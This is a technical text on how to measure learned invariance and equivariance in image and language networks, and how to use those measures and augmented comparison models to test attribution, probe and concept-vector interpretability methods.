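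Convolutional networks lose much of their theoretical advantage through aliasing, which happens when coarse sampling turns fine detail into a false pattern. Suppose a row of pixels reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and a layer keeps every second value, starting with the first. The layer returns 0, 0, 0, but if the row shifts by one pixel, it returns 1, 1, 1. Activation functions can also cause aliasing, because they add sharp bends to smooth patterns. They act on each position separately, so when the input shifts by a whole pixel, their output shifts by the same amount, and a test that uses only whole-pixel shifts will miss the problem. The Lie derivative depends on shifts of a fraction of a pixel, so it detects this aliasing.

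The derivative also divides the error among layers. If h computes the activations of a layer and r is the rest of the network, then

L(r∘h)(x) = (Lr)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x),

where L is the Lie derivative and J describes how r responds to small changes in h(x). The first term is the error that r adds, and the second is the error from h after r has magnified or reduced it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from activation functions and from layers that reduce the image's resolution. In transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which converts the image into patches. But a layer that contributes little to the output error may still have disorderly activations, because r may suppress them.

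### Where the measures disagree

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, reached a different conclusion about architecture. For each channel, they take the activations for a transformed image. They then apply the same transformation to every channel's activations for the original image and find the channel that matches best. They score the match by correlation because the more common measure, cosine similarity, depends heavily on average activation. For example, the patterns (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a correlation of −1 but a cosine similarity of 0.995.

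Bruintjes and colleagues measured equivariance to shifts and rotations in the early and middle layers of six networks, and found more of it in the four convolutional networks than in a vision transformer and a related design called MLP-Mixer. This is compatible with the results of Gruver and colleagues, who compared whole networks by their outputs. Bruintjes and colleagues found that the networks with the least rotation equivariance in their inner layers had the most at the end. Their measure may also underrate transformers, since it tests for a match in a single channel and would miss a pattern spread across many.

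They also found that networks with fewer channels learned more shift equivariance, as did networks trained with some kinds of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). But training a small network on digits rotated by random quarter turns made no clear difference to rotation equivariance except in the late layers. A task's symmetry can therefore affect a network's late layers without much affecting the earlier layers that a probe might read.

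*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance and invariance separately, without requiring the tester to specify how activations should change. For a given layer, it looks for pairs of weighted combinations of image locations, one applied to the activations before the transformation and one to those after, that are strongly correlated. The average correlation is the equivariance score. The invariance score also requires the two combinations to use similar weights, so it falls when information moves to other locations. As a check, Lin, Farrahi and Cai rotated, shifted and rescaled a layer's activations directly. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score dropped sharply, while random activations scored near zero on both.

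They then applied small rotations, shifts and changes of scale to photographs. In the convolutional network ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 in the last. In a vision transformer it stayed between 0.44 and 0.59, so the large difference that Bruintjes and colleagues found in early layers had almost gone by the last layer. Invariance was at most 0.28 in the convolutional networks and about 0.06 in the transformer. By comparison, Lenc and Vedaldi classed 99.6% of the channels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer as approximately invariant to mirroring. Much of this gap arises because Lenc and Vedaldi still call a channel invariant if its activations move with the image, whereas SEIS counts that movement against invariance.

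In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) use normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 when each determines the other. If a layer is equivariant, its activations for x and gx determine each other exactly, because the change between them can be undone, so their normalised mutual information must be 1. A lower value rules out equivariance, but a value of 1 does not prove it.

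They tested this on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels. For a filter that detects edges in one direction, the measure was 0.195 after a quarter turn and 1 after a half turn. The half turn only reverses the sign of the filter's output, and the measure detected this rule without the researchers specifying it. The measure is uninformative when nearly every input has a unique output, as in real networks. Each output then determines its partner even if the researchers shuffle the pairs, so the shuffled data also score close to 1.

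For real networks, the paper uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities. One records how similar the activations are for each pair of original images, and the other does the same for the transformed images. If the transformation only rotates or reflects the activation vectors, the similarities do not change and CKA equals 1. Schlesinger and colleagues applied CKA to convolutional networks, transformers and other designs on tasks including image recognition, colourisation and fluid flow.

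CKA contradicts the older measures on some networks known to be equivariant. On a network built to be exactly equivariant to rotations of a set of points, the Lie derivative error was 0.9999, the highest of four networks, while an untrained network had the lowest, 0.25. CKA ranked the equivariant network first and the untrained one last. The Lie derivative measure failed because the tester must supply g′, and the usual choice was wrong for this network. SEIS also failed on networks in which a rotation mixes channels as well as locations, scoring them as if they had lost the information.

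But CKA can miss a real loss of equivariance. When the researchers discarded some of a layer's positions, aliasing raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, yet CKA stayed at 0.999. CKA also does not supply a map M_g, so a tester cannot use it to predict what a concept score should become.

Any of these measures may include error from the transformation itself, since most rotations alter pixel values before the image reaches the network. Schlesinger and colleagues estimate this error by applying CKA to the raw pixels. In one test with rotations other than quarter turns, CKA fell short of 1 by 0.00012 for the pixels and 0.00037 for the network's activations.

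### What to ask of a concept vector at each layer

An example network takes a row of four pixels, (a, b, c, d). Mirroring turns the row into (d, c, b, a). The early layer computes (a, d, b), the middle layer keeps (a, d), and the output is a + d. The table shows each layer's values for two rows of pixels that differ only in c.

| | (5, 2, 7, 1) | Its mirror image | (5, 2, 3, 1) | Its mirror image |
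|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 5, 7) | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 5, 3) |
| Middle layer | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Output | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The output is invariant under the transformation, so any concept score computed from it alone must stay the same. A concept vector would therefore pass a symmetry test here regardless of what it represented.

The middle layer is equivariant, and M_g swaps its two entries. For a concept vector w, the score on the mirrored input is

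w · M_g h(x) = (M_gᵀw) · h(x),

where M_gᵀ is the transpose of M_g. The vector (1, 0) represents "bright left end", and its score falls from 5 to 1. M_gᵀ turns it into (0, 1), the vector for "bright right end", which scores 1 on the original. The tester can therefore require the "left" score after mirroring to equal the "right" score before it. Only a vector that M_gᵀ leaves unchanged, such as (1, 1) for "bright ends", should keep the same score. Lenc and Vedaldi used this relation to adjust a linear classifier that distinguished cat faces from dog faces. It performed almost as well on rotated and rescaled images as on the originals, while the unadjusted classifier soon failed.

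The early layer is neither invariant nor equivariant. Both originals give (5, 1, 2), but their mirror images give different third entries, so no rule can predict the new activations from the old ones. The tester therefore cannot predict the score of the vector (0, 0, 1) after mirroring. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) give the third entry no weight, so the tester can apply the same requirements to them as in the middle layer. The third unit is inactive, meaning that the rest of the network does not use it, so the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues would exclude it. A probe could still give it weight, because a probe reads every unit.

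For a single concept vector in a real network, the tester can therefore skip the full map and predict w · h(gx) directly from h(x). With 1,000 activations, this regression has 1,001 coefficients instead of about a million. If it predicts poorly on new images, the tester should choose another layer or leave the concept out. If it predicts well, the score changes consistently, but that change may still be wrong for the concept. For example, suppose the score of a "bright left end" vector on a mirrored image always equals the "bright top edge" score on the original image. The regression would predict the score perfectly even though the vector is wrongly labelled.

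## Using data augmentation to build comparison models

The measurements described so far show how invariant one network is. A tester can also train several networks that differ in their invariance and check whether an interpretability method detects the difference. A network made for this purpose, with a known degree of invariance, is called a comparison model. Testers usually make one through data augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of the training data.

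If a transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged, each transformed copy of an input keeps the original label. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) defines full augmentation as using every member of the group. With quarter turns, one photograph of a cat becomes four images labelled "cat". The architecture stays the same, so the network has to learn from these examples that orientation does not matter.

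An architecture can instead guarantee invariance. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so the sum of a convolutional layer's output over all positions is invariant to them. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trained one small network that kept every position and another that, like most convolutional networks, skipped some. Both classified about 80% of images correctly. Only the first was exactly invariant to shifts, and it stayed invariant for images at sizes it had never seen.

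Aliasing can break this guarantee, even when a layer blurs its input before sampling it. Suppose a layer blurs a row of pixels, keeps every second value and then sets values below 5 to zero. If the row has one bright pixel in fourth place, blurring gives (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0), and sampling gives (0, 4, 4, 0). If the bright pixel moves one place to the left, the sampled row is (1, 6, 1, 0). Both sampled rows add up to 8, but after the layer sets the small values to zero, the sums are 0 and 6. The tester should therefore measure the invariance of a built-in model too.

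### How far learned invariance reaches

Image classifiers usually train on random crops, which show the same object at different positions and sizes. Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 photographs to test whether this had made six convolutional networks invariant to a one-pixel shift. When they cropped the photographs as in training, the shift changed the top class in 6% and 14% of cases for two versions of ResNet50. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the figures rose to 20% and 29%.

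To find out why, they compared each test photograph with the ten most similar training images. Although all the test photographs had been cropped as in training, the top class changed in nearly 30% of cases for the least typical photographs and almost never for the most typical. The networks had learned to ignore shifts mainly in images similar to their training images.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, trained networks on rotated digits and found that some of the learned invariance carried over to unfamiliar images. On those images, the trained networks' activations just before the classifier were much less sensitive to rotation than those of untrained networks, and only slightly more sensitive than those of networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

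Networks also learn invariance without augmentation. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, measured it as

1 − d(h(x), h(gx)) / d(h(x), h(gx′)),

where h gives the activations before the classifier, d is the cosine distance and x′ is a different image. A score of 1 means complete invariance, and a score near 0 means that transforming an image changes the activations about as much as replacing it. They applied this measure to a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, mostly because the photographs themselves vary in these ways. Standard augmentation added a little invariance to shifts and almost none to changes of scale.

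Training reduced invariance to rotation, perhaps because most photographs are upright. Fabrics such as velvet and wool were an exception, since rotation accounted well for the differences between photographs of the same fabric. A network trained without rotated copies may therefore still be fairly invariant to rotation for some classes, so the tester cannot assume that its invariance is zero.

### Invariant outputs over layers that change

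Kvinge and colleagues trained ten copies of an ordinary convolutional network on randomly rotated digits, and ten copies of a network whose layers have built-in symmetry under 45° rotations. All 20 trained for 2,000 steps and classified over 98% of test digits correctly. In the ordinary networks, invariance increased during training in the output and in the activations just before the classifier. Equivariance in the earlier layers did not increase, at least when the researchers assumed that rotating the image should rotate each channel. This agrees with the late-layer effect that Bruintjes and colleagues found for quarter turns. A probe of an early layer may therefore still respond to rotation even when the probe is working correctly.

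The choice of measure also affects which network appears more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues averaged the distance from each rotated copy's activations to the mean across copies, then divided by the typical distance between different images. The built-in networks were more invariant when measured by ordinary distance, but the augmented ones were more invariant when measured by cosine similarity. At the output, untrained networks looked most invariant, probably because they barely respond to any change in the image. The tester should choose a measure that suits the explanation before running the test. Cosine similarity, for example, ignores changes in the length of the activation vector, even though those changes would alter a concept score.

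Gerken and Kessel studied ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights. They proved that with full augmentation, an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant on every input at every stage of training. Neither the random starting weights nor the augmented data favour any orientation, so the networks' individual biases cancel on average. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) showed that the networks need not be infinitely wide.

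In one experiment, networks predicted the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs unlike the training data, the predictions of single networks varied across the four orientations by 82% of the typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles. Because an attribution method treats an ensemble as a single function, the ensemble can serve as a nearly invariant comparison model. It is less suitable for testing a probe, because the activations inside each member may still change when the input is rotated.

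The same is true of a simpler construction, which averages one network's outputs over all four quarter turns of an image. Turning the image only reorders the four outputs, so their average is exactly invariant, but the network's layers are unchanged.

Adapting a pretrained model is another option that takes little compute. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) report that simple methods can greatly improve the invariance of pretrained vision models without fine-tuning them. Because such methods leave the original weights unchanged, probes of the inner layers would give the same results before and after the adaptation.

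### Training on paraphrases

For language, a tester can train a model on reworded instructions or questions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tried this with robot-control models that receive camera images and a written instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered one model's success rate on one set of tasks by 10.4 percentage points. Further training on paraphrases removed this loss and reduced the loss on paraphrases kept out of training from 8.0 points to 2.0. A matched control, trained further without the paraphrases, still lost 10.0 and 7.2 points, respectively.

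Further training alone lowered the control's success on the original instructions by 2.8 points, and the augmented model's success fell by 3.2. Comparing the augmented model with the untouched one would have mixed the effect of further training with that of the paraphrases. In a second model, the researchers checked that augmentation had not taught the robot to ignore its instructions. Given the wrong instruction, it completed the original task 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before augmentation.

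Small differences in training may not produce models that a tester can rank. Two versions of the second model were trained with paraphrases used at probabilities of 0.5 and 1. Paraphrasing changed their success rates by −4.0 and +2.0 points, respectively, but the 95% intervals overlapped (−10.0 to +2.0 and −4.0 to +8.0).

Ordinary language models also leave less room for improvement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers of 42 models to 30 questions and their paraphrases. Average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings. But averages can hide larger effects. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that sensitivity depends on the type of paraphrase, so one could train a series of models that differ in their exposure to one type at a time.

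The inner layers again need a separate check. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted maps that predict how activations change when a prompt asks about a particular property of the input. In Llama 3 8B, maps fitted on paraphrases of a question about emotion worked about as well as maps fitted on the original question, but mainly in the deeper layers. In a vision-language model asked about artistic style, the paraphrase maps worked about as well as the originals in all but the earliest layers.

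### A graded series

One augmented model and one ordinary model allow only a single comparison. A stronger test uses a series of networks that differ only in the range of rotations applied to their training images, for example up to 0°, 15°, 45° and 180° in either direction, plus a network that is invariant by construction. For each network, the tester measures how much the explanations change when the images are rotated, relative to how much they differ between images. A sound method should put the networks in the same order as direct measurements of their invariance.

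Five networks can be ranked in 120 ways, so a random ranking would be correct less than 1% of the time. A method that always returns the same explanation would pass a test on the invariant network alone, but it would show zero change for all five networks and so could not rank them. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested explanations on a network trained with data augmentation, though a graded series of networks is a harder test.

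The test needs several angles, because no single angle separates all the training ranges:

| Rotations in training | Test at 10° | Test at 30° | Test at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outside range | Outside range | Outside range |
| Up to 15° | Within range | Outside range | Outside range |
| Up to 45° | Within range | Within range | Outside range |
| Up to 180° | Within range | Within range | Within range |

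Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a series of this kind in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, although not to test interpretability methods. Their networks use Mamba, a design that processes an image as sequences of patches. The output error in the table compares the network's outputs before and after quarter turns, and the other columns give accuracy on the same test images at each orientation.

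| Rotations in training | Output error | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 88.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
| Up to 30° | 0.440 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Up to 120° | 0.158 | 86.5% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Up to 180° | 0.179 | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| None, symmetry built in | 0.0003 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The third network never saw images rotated by 180°, and its accuracy is lowest at that angle. Yet its output error is slightly lower than that of the network trained on all rotations. A method that contradicts the order of the two networks' training ranges could therefore be right about their outputs. The training range is only a way to produce different degrees of invariance, so the measured invariance should be the ground truth. If two networks have about the same measured invariance, the test should not require a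 method to rank them in a particular order.

The ground truth for a probe should come from the layer it reads. If augmentation changes only the late layers, a correct probe of an early layer should show no trend across the series of models. A method that reported growing invariance at every layer would fail this second test.

### Keeping the rest equal

The networks should have the same architecture, size, starting weights, training images and number of training steps. Size alone can outweigh the range of augmentation. A larger version of Zhao and colleagues' ordinary network, trained with rotations up to 30°, had an output error of 0.150, lower than that of any ordinary network in the table. Starting weights also affected invariance when Kvinge and colleagues trained classifiers on overhead images of ships. Networks that started from random weights had more rotation-invariant activations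 before the classifier than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Image processing should match too, so the network trained without rotations should receive images that have been rotated and then rotated back. If the method includes a probe, fitting it on rotated images could make the probe invariant to rotation even if the network is not.

Accuracy is harder to equalise. In Zhao and colleagues' series, upright accuracy fell as the training range widened, so a method that responded only to accuracy could have ranked the four ordinary networks by range. Overall accuracy can also hide changes in particular classes. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that random crops raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy for about 12% of classes, by as much as 22 points. The tester should therefore compare accuracy class by class on upright images.

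Networks trained for the same number of steps may differ in accuracy. Stopping each one at the same accuracy avoids this but makes their training lengths differ. The tester can run the comparison both ways, and if the method recovers the measured order each time, neither difference is likely to explain the result. Training several copies of each network from different starting weights shows how much the explanations vary by chance. If copies with the same training range but different accuracies receive similar scores, accuracy is less likely to explain the result.

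Accuracy on rotated images should be checked separately, and average accuracy is not enough. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that augmentation improves accuracy under random rotations and shifts but does little for the worst case. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) rotated each image in steps of 1° and also reported worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as wrong if the network misclassifies it at any angle.

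High accuracy on rotated images does not show how a network achieves it. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on rotated digits and obtained an error of 1.14%, which is within the range of 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

The network with built-in invariance is the hardest to match to the others. Zhao and colleagues' version had 10 million parameters, compared with 30 million for the ordinary network, and its layers worked differently, so a method might distinguish the two for reasons unrelated to invariance. The tester should therefore also score how the method ranks the augmented networks without the built-in one. For attribution methods, averaging an ordinary network's outputs over quarter turns of the input gives a model that has the same weights and is exactly invariant to quarter turns, but not to other rotations.

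## Working out and scoring what a correct explanation should do

Comparison models show whether a method detects differences between networks. To judge a method on a single network, the tester must know how the explanation of gx should relate to the explanation of x. For an exactly invariant network, this relation follows from f(gx) = f(x), but it also depends on the kind of method.

### Gradients

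Suppose the transformation g is a matrix that multiplies the list of inputs. Differentiating both sides of f(gx) = f(x) with respect to x gives gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient. Therefore

∇f(gx) = (g⁻¹)ᵀ∇f(x).

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this rule and use it to derive rules for other attribution methods. Shifts, quarter turns and reorderings only move values around, so their matrices are permutations. The inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose, so (g⁻¹)ᵀ equals g and the gradient map moves in the same way as the image.

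Other symmetries change the map in other ways. The area of a rectangle, f(x) = x₁x₂, stays the same if g doubles the width and halves the height. For a rectangle 1 wide and 4 high, the gradient of f is (4, 1). Applying g makes the rectangle 2 by 2, and the gradient becomes (2, 2), as the rule predicts. A tester who expected the gradient to change the same way as the rectangle would have predicted (8, ½) and rejected a correct map.

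Many attribution methods multiply the gradient by the input, which again changes the expected response. For the rectangle, the products are (4, 4) both before and after. Rotating a point from (5, 0) to (3, 4) keeps its squared distance from the origin at 25, and the gradient of the squared distance rotates with the point, from (10, 0) to (6, 8). The products don't rotate in the same way. They change from (50, 0) to (18, 32), while rotating (50, 0) would give (30, 40). The guarantee for these methods therefore covers only permutations, such as reordering the points in a 3D scan, and not rotations of the points' coordinates.

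### Methods that need a baseline

Other methods compare the input with a baseline that represents missing information. *Integrated gradients*, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), follows a straight line from the baseline x̄ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for vision and a vector of zeros for text.

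If we apply a permutation g to both the input and the baseline, every point on the line between them moves too. The gradients and the differences xᵢ − x̄ᵢ move in the same way, so the attribution map moves with the input. In practice, software keeps the baseline fixed, so this is guaranteed only if g leaves the baseline unchanged, gx̄ = x̄.

The same condition applies to methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value and record the drop in the output. Suppose a model returns the largest reading in a trace, and the trace is (0, 5, 1, 0). With a baseline of zeros, replacing the peak lowers the output from 5 to 1, so the peak scores 4. It also scores 4 after the trace shifts to (0, 0, 5, 1). With the baseline (0, 3, 0, 0), the peak is replaced by 3 in the first trace and scores 2, but it is replaced by 0 in the second and scores 4. Shifting the trace doesn't change the model's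 output, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the baseline.

An invariant baseline can still produce misleading attributions. A black image looks the same after any quarter turn, but with it as the baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, since xᵢ − x̄ᵢ = 0. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared a black baseline with 1,000 random training images on a network that classified small photographs. The black baseline gave dark pixels little credit even where they mattered, and averaging over the random baselines gave them much more. A symmetry test would not reveal this bias, because the bias rotates with the image.

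### Shifting the input and the model together

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested attribution methods with a different kind of transformation, adding a constant m to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b, changing its bias to b − w·m gives the same activation for x + m as the original unit gave for x. The two networks then have the same outputs and gradients on corresponding inputs. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' attribution maps should match too, a requirement they call input invariance.

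For example, the model f₁(x) = 2x returns 6 for the input 3. Shifting the input by m = −1 makes it 2, and the adjusted model f₂(x) = 2x + 2 also returns 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but the gradient times the input falls from 6 to 4.

Both tests used a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The first shifted the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], and the second added a checkerboard pattern. Plain gradients pass both tests by construction. The table shows whether the maps from five other methods stayed the same.

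| Method | Shifted by −1 | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes | Yes |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. PatternAttribution works similarly but takes its reference point from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, which a constant shift does not affect. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, passed or failed depending on the method used to produce those maps.

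In one test, the researchers solved for a shift that would make the gradient times the input look like a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The network still recognised the digit, but the maps from every attribution method except PatternAttribution showed a cat.

Whether this test is fair depends on whether the baseline should shift with the input. In the small example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives a score of f₁(3) − f₁(0) = 6 for the first model and f₂(2) − f₂(0) = 4 for the second. These scores measure changes from different starting points, because an input of 0 to the second model corresponds to an input of 1 to the first. If the second model's baseline shifts to −1 along with the input, its score becomes f₂(2) − f₂(−1) = 6, which matches the first.

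*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) states as an axiom that the score of a temperature should not depend on whether the model receives it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) specifies that the baseline must change units too. By this standard, the test was flawed rather than integrated gradients, because the testers converted the input without converting the baseline.

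The defence works less well for methods whose baseline is hidden. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation implicitly use a baseline of zero, which it calls reasonable but arbitrary, so users of these methods have no explicit baseline to convert. For methods with an explicit baseline, Kindermans and colleagues note that anyone would notice a cat on a picture of a digit, but a similar distortion in audio or text could easily go unseen. They suggest normalising the data to cancel the shift, which would have fixed many of the methods here but would not cover every transformation.

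Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) raise a different objection in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, arguing that Kindermans and colleagues judge global methods by a local property. Gradients measure local importance, or how the output responds to a small change in the input, while integrated gradients measures global importance, or how much each feature contributed to the total output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no attribution map can in general both satisfy completeness and depend only on the local linear rule the network is applying.

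One of their examples has the output x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The same local rule makes x₁ three times as influential as x₂ at both points. The scores differ because a larger share of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ matters more.

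Srinivas and Fleuret trace the conflict to the biases. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, so a map with D scores cannot record all of them. They therefore score the biases separately. In the small example, both models have a gradient of 2, but the bias score changes from 0 to 2. The bias score shows where the two models differ, which a map of the inputs alone cannot do.

The input-shift test therefore fairly tests a complete procedure, including its default baseline and preprocessing, but it does not show that integrated gradients fails when the baseline is specified correctly. For every symmetry test, a tester should state whether the baseline moves with the input, since moving it can turn a failure into a pass.

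### Influential training examples

Some methods explain a prediction by scoring training examples instead of pixels. If the model gives x and gx the same output, each training example should get the same score for both inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar distinguish methods that use the model's loss (its error on an example) from those that compare activations.

Loss-based methods estimate how training on one example would change the loss on another. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the scores from these methods are invariant if the network is invariant. But their proof uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights, so the network must also stay invariant when its weights change slightly. This is true of architectures with the symmetry built in, but may not be true of a network that learned the symmetry.

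The model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is symmetric in its inputs if training has set both weights to 1. Swapping the inputs (3, 1) leaves the output at 4 but changes the derivatives with respect to the weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). If a training example's influence is scored by the dot product of its derivatives with these, an example with inputs (2, 0) scores 6 before the swap and 2 after it. The score is right to change, because training on that example would change only θ₁ and break the symmetry. If the architecture uses one shared weight, f(x) = θ(x₁ + x₂), the derivative is 4 both times and the score stays the same.

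Activation-based methods compare h(x), a layer's activations for input x, with the activations of training examples. SimplEx, for example, reconstructs h(x) as a weighted mixture of training activations and reports the weights. These methods are guaranteed to give the same explanation for x and its transformed version gx only at a layer where h(gx) = h(x).

### Concept vectors on an equivariant layer

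As in the example of the mirrored pixels, a concept score on an equivariant layer, where h(gx) = M_g h(x), is sure to stay fixed only if M_gᵀw = w. (If the activations never vary in some direction, w can differ from M_gᵀw in that direction without any effect.)

Suppose a layer has four channels that respond to an edge at the top, right, bottom and left of an object, and a clockwise quarter turn shifts each activation to the next channel. The activations (3, 0, 1, 0) become (0, 3, 0, 1). The vector w = (1, 0, 0, 0) gives a score of 3 before the turn and 0 after it. This change is correct if w is meant to represent "edge at the top" but wrong if it is meant to represent "has an edge". Averaging M_gᵀw over all four turns gives (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives a score of 1 both before and after the turn.

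The averaged vector loses information because it gives the same score to one strong edge, (4, 0, 0, 0), and four weak ones, (1, 1, 1, 1). No invariant linear score can distinguish them, because invariance forces all four weights to be equal. Taking the largest activation is also invariant and gives 4 and 1, but it is not linear. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* describes a related problem with dictionaries of latents. An ordinary SAE may need several directions for one object at different orientations, which makes the feature harder to identify.

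### The Inv and Equiv scores

Crabbé and van der Schaar turn these expectations into two scores. For an explanation e of an input x and a group G with |G| members,

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)],

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g′e(x)],

where each sum runs over every g in G, g′ is the expected change in the explanation, and s measures similarity. For numerical explanations, s is the cosine similarity, and for lists of concepts marked present or absent, it is the share of entries that match. Attribution maps call for Equiv, while example and concept scores call for Inv. A score of 1 means that every explanation responded as expected.

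Scores below 1 can look better than they are. The sum includes the identity, the transformation that does nothing, and it always contributes a perfect match if the method is deterministic. Mirroring generates a group of two, so a method whose maps are completely unrelated after mirroring, with a similarity of 0, still scores 0.5. For the four quarter turns, it scores 0.25. If S is the reported score and n is the size of the group, leaving out the identity gives

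(nS − 1)/(n − 1).

The correction hardly matters for large groups such as the reorderings of 1,000 points.

Rare concepts inflate the scores further. If two unrelated lists each mark 5% of concepts as present, they agree on average on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of entries. The Inv score, averaged over the four quarter-turn rotations including the identity, would then be 0.929. To correct for this, the tester can subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance. An agreement of 95% then becomes (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

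Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated maps if all their scores are positive. Two large maps of independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The tester can measure the baseline for unrelated maps by comparing each map with the expected map for a different image. If the explanation method is random, the tester should also measure the similarity between repeated runs on the same image, since these can differ. If repeated runs have a similarity of 0.8, a score of 0.8 after a quarter turn is no evidence that the turn itself lowered the similarity.

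### Twelve methods on seven datasets

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 methods on networks designed to be invariant, or nearly so.

| Dataset | Inputs | Symmetry | Network | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Heartbeats of 187 readings | Shifts in time | Convolutional | 1,000 |
| Mutagenicity | Molecules as graphs | Renumbering the atoms | Graph network | 433 |
| ModelNet40 | Objects as 1,000 points in 3D | Reordering the points | Deep Set | 1,000 |
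| IMDb | Film reviews | Reordering the words | Word counts only | 500 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing, with a black border | Shifts within the border | Convolutional | 500 |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 | Photographs | Quarter turns and reflections | WideResNet | 500 each |

The first five networks are invariant by construction. The Deep Set, for example, processes each point separately and then takes the maximum over all of them, so their order cannot affect the output. The WideResNets are only approximately invariant. They also have some symmetry under 45° rotations, but the researchers left those rotations out because they blur the image.

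A set of 1,000 points has too many orderings to test them all, so the researchers drew 50 random reorderings for each point cloud and each molecule. With 1,000 test inputs, this gave 50,000 comparisons. They calculated a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the average score is off by more than 0.02. This accounts for the error from sampling reorderings, but a different set of test inputs could still give a different average.

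Four of the six methods that produce attribution maps (integrated gradients, DeepLift, Feature Ablation and Feature Occlusion) used a baseline of zeros, which every symmetry in the study leaves unchanged. They behaved as the theory predicts on the invariant networks. The other two, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, consistently failed because they use random baselines. In five examples chosen to illustrate Gradient Shap's failures on images of clothing, the cosine similarity between the actual and expected maps was 0.06 to 0.21, although the network's prediction had not changed.

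The two loss-based methods, influence functions and TracIn, were invariant throughout. To save computation, the researchers applied them only to the network's last layer and to 100 training examples. Using only the last layer makes invariance easier to achieve, because the derivatives for that layer depend only on its inputs and outputs. SimplEx and a simpler similarity measure were invariant at invariant layers but not at equivariant ones.

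The two concept methods showed the same pattern. One fits a linear concept vector (CAV), and the other fits a curved boundary around a concept's examples (CAR). The study used only two to four concepts per dataset, such as "shoe" for clothing, "container" for 3D objects and certain toxic groups of atoms for molecules. The symmetries leave all of these unchanged, so a change in the concept classifier's answer was a real error. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue more broadly that the answer should stay the same because a symmetry preserves the information in the input. That reasoning would wrongly penalise a classifier for a concept like "facing left".

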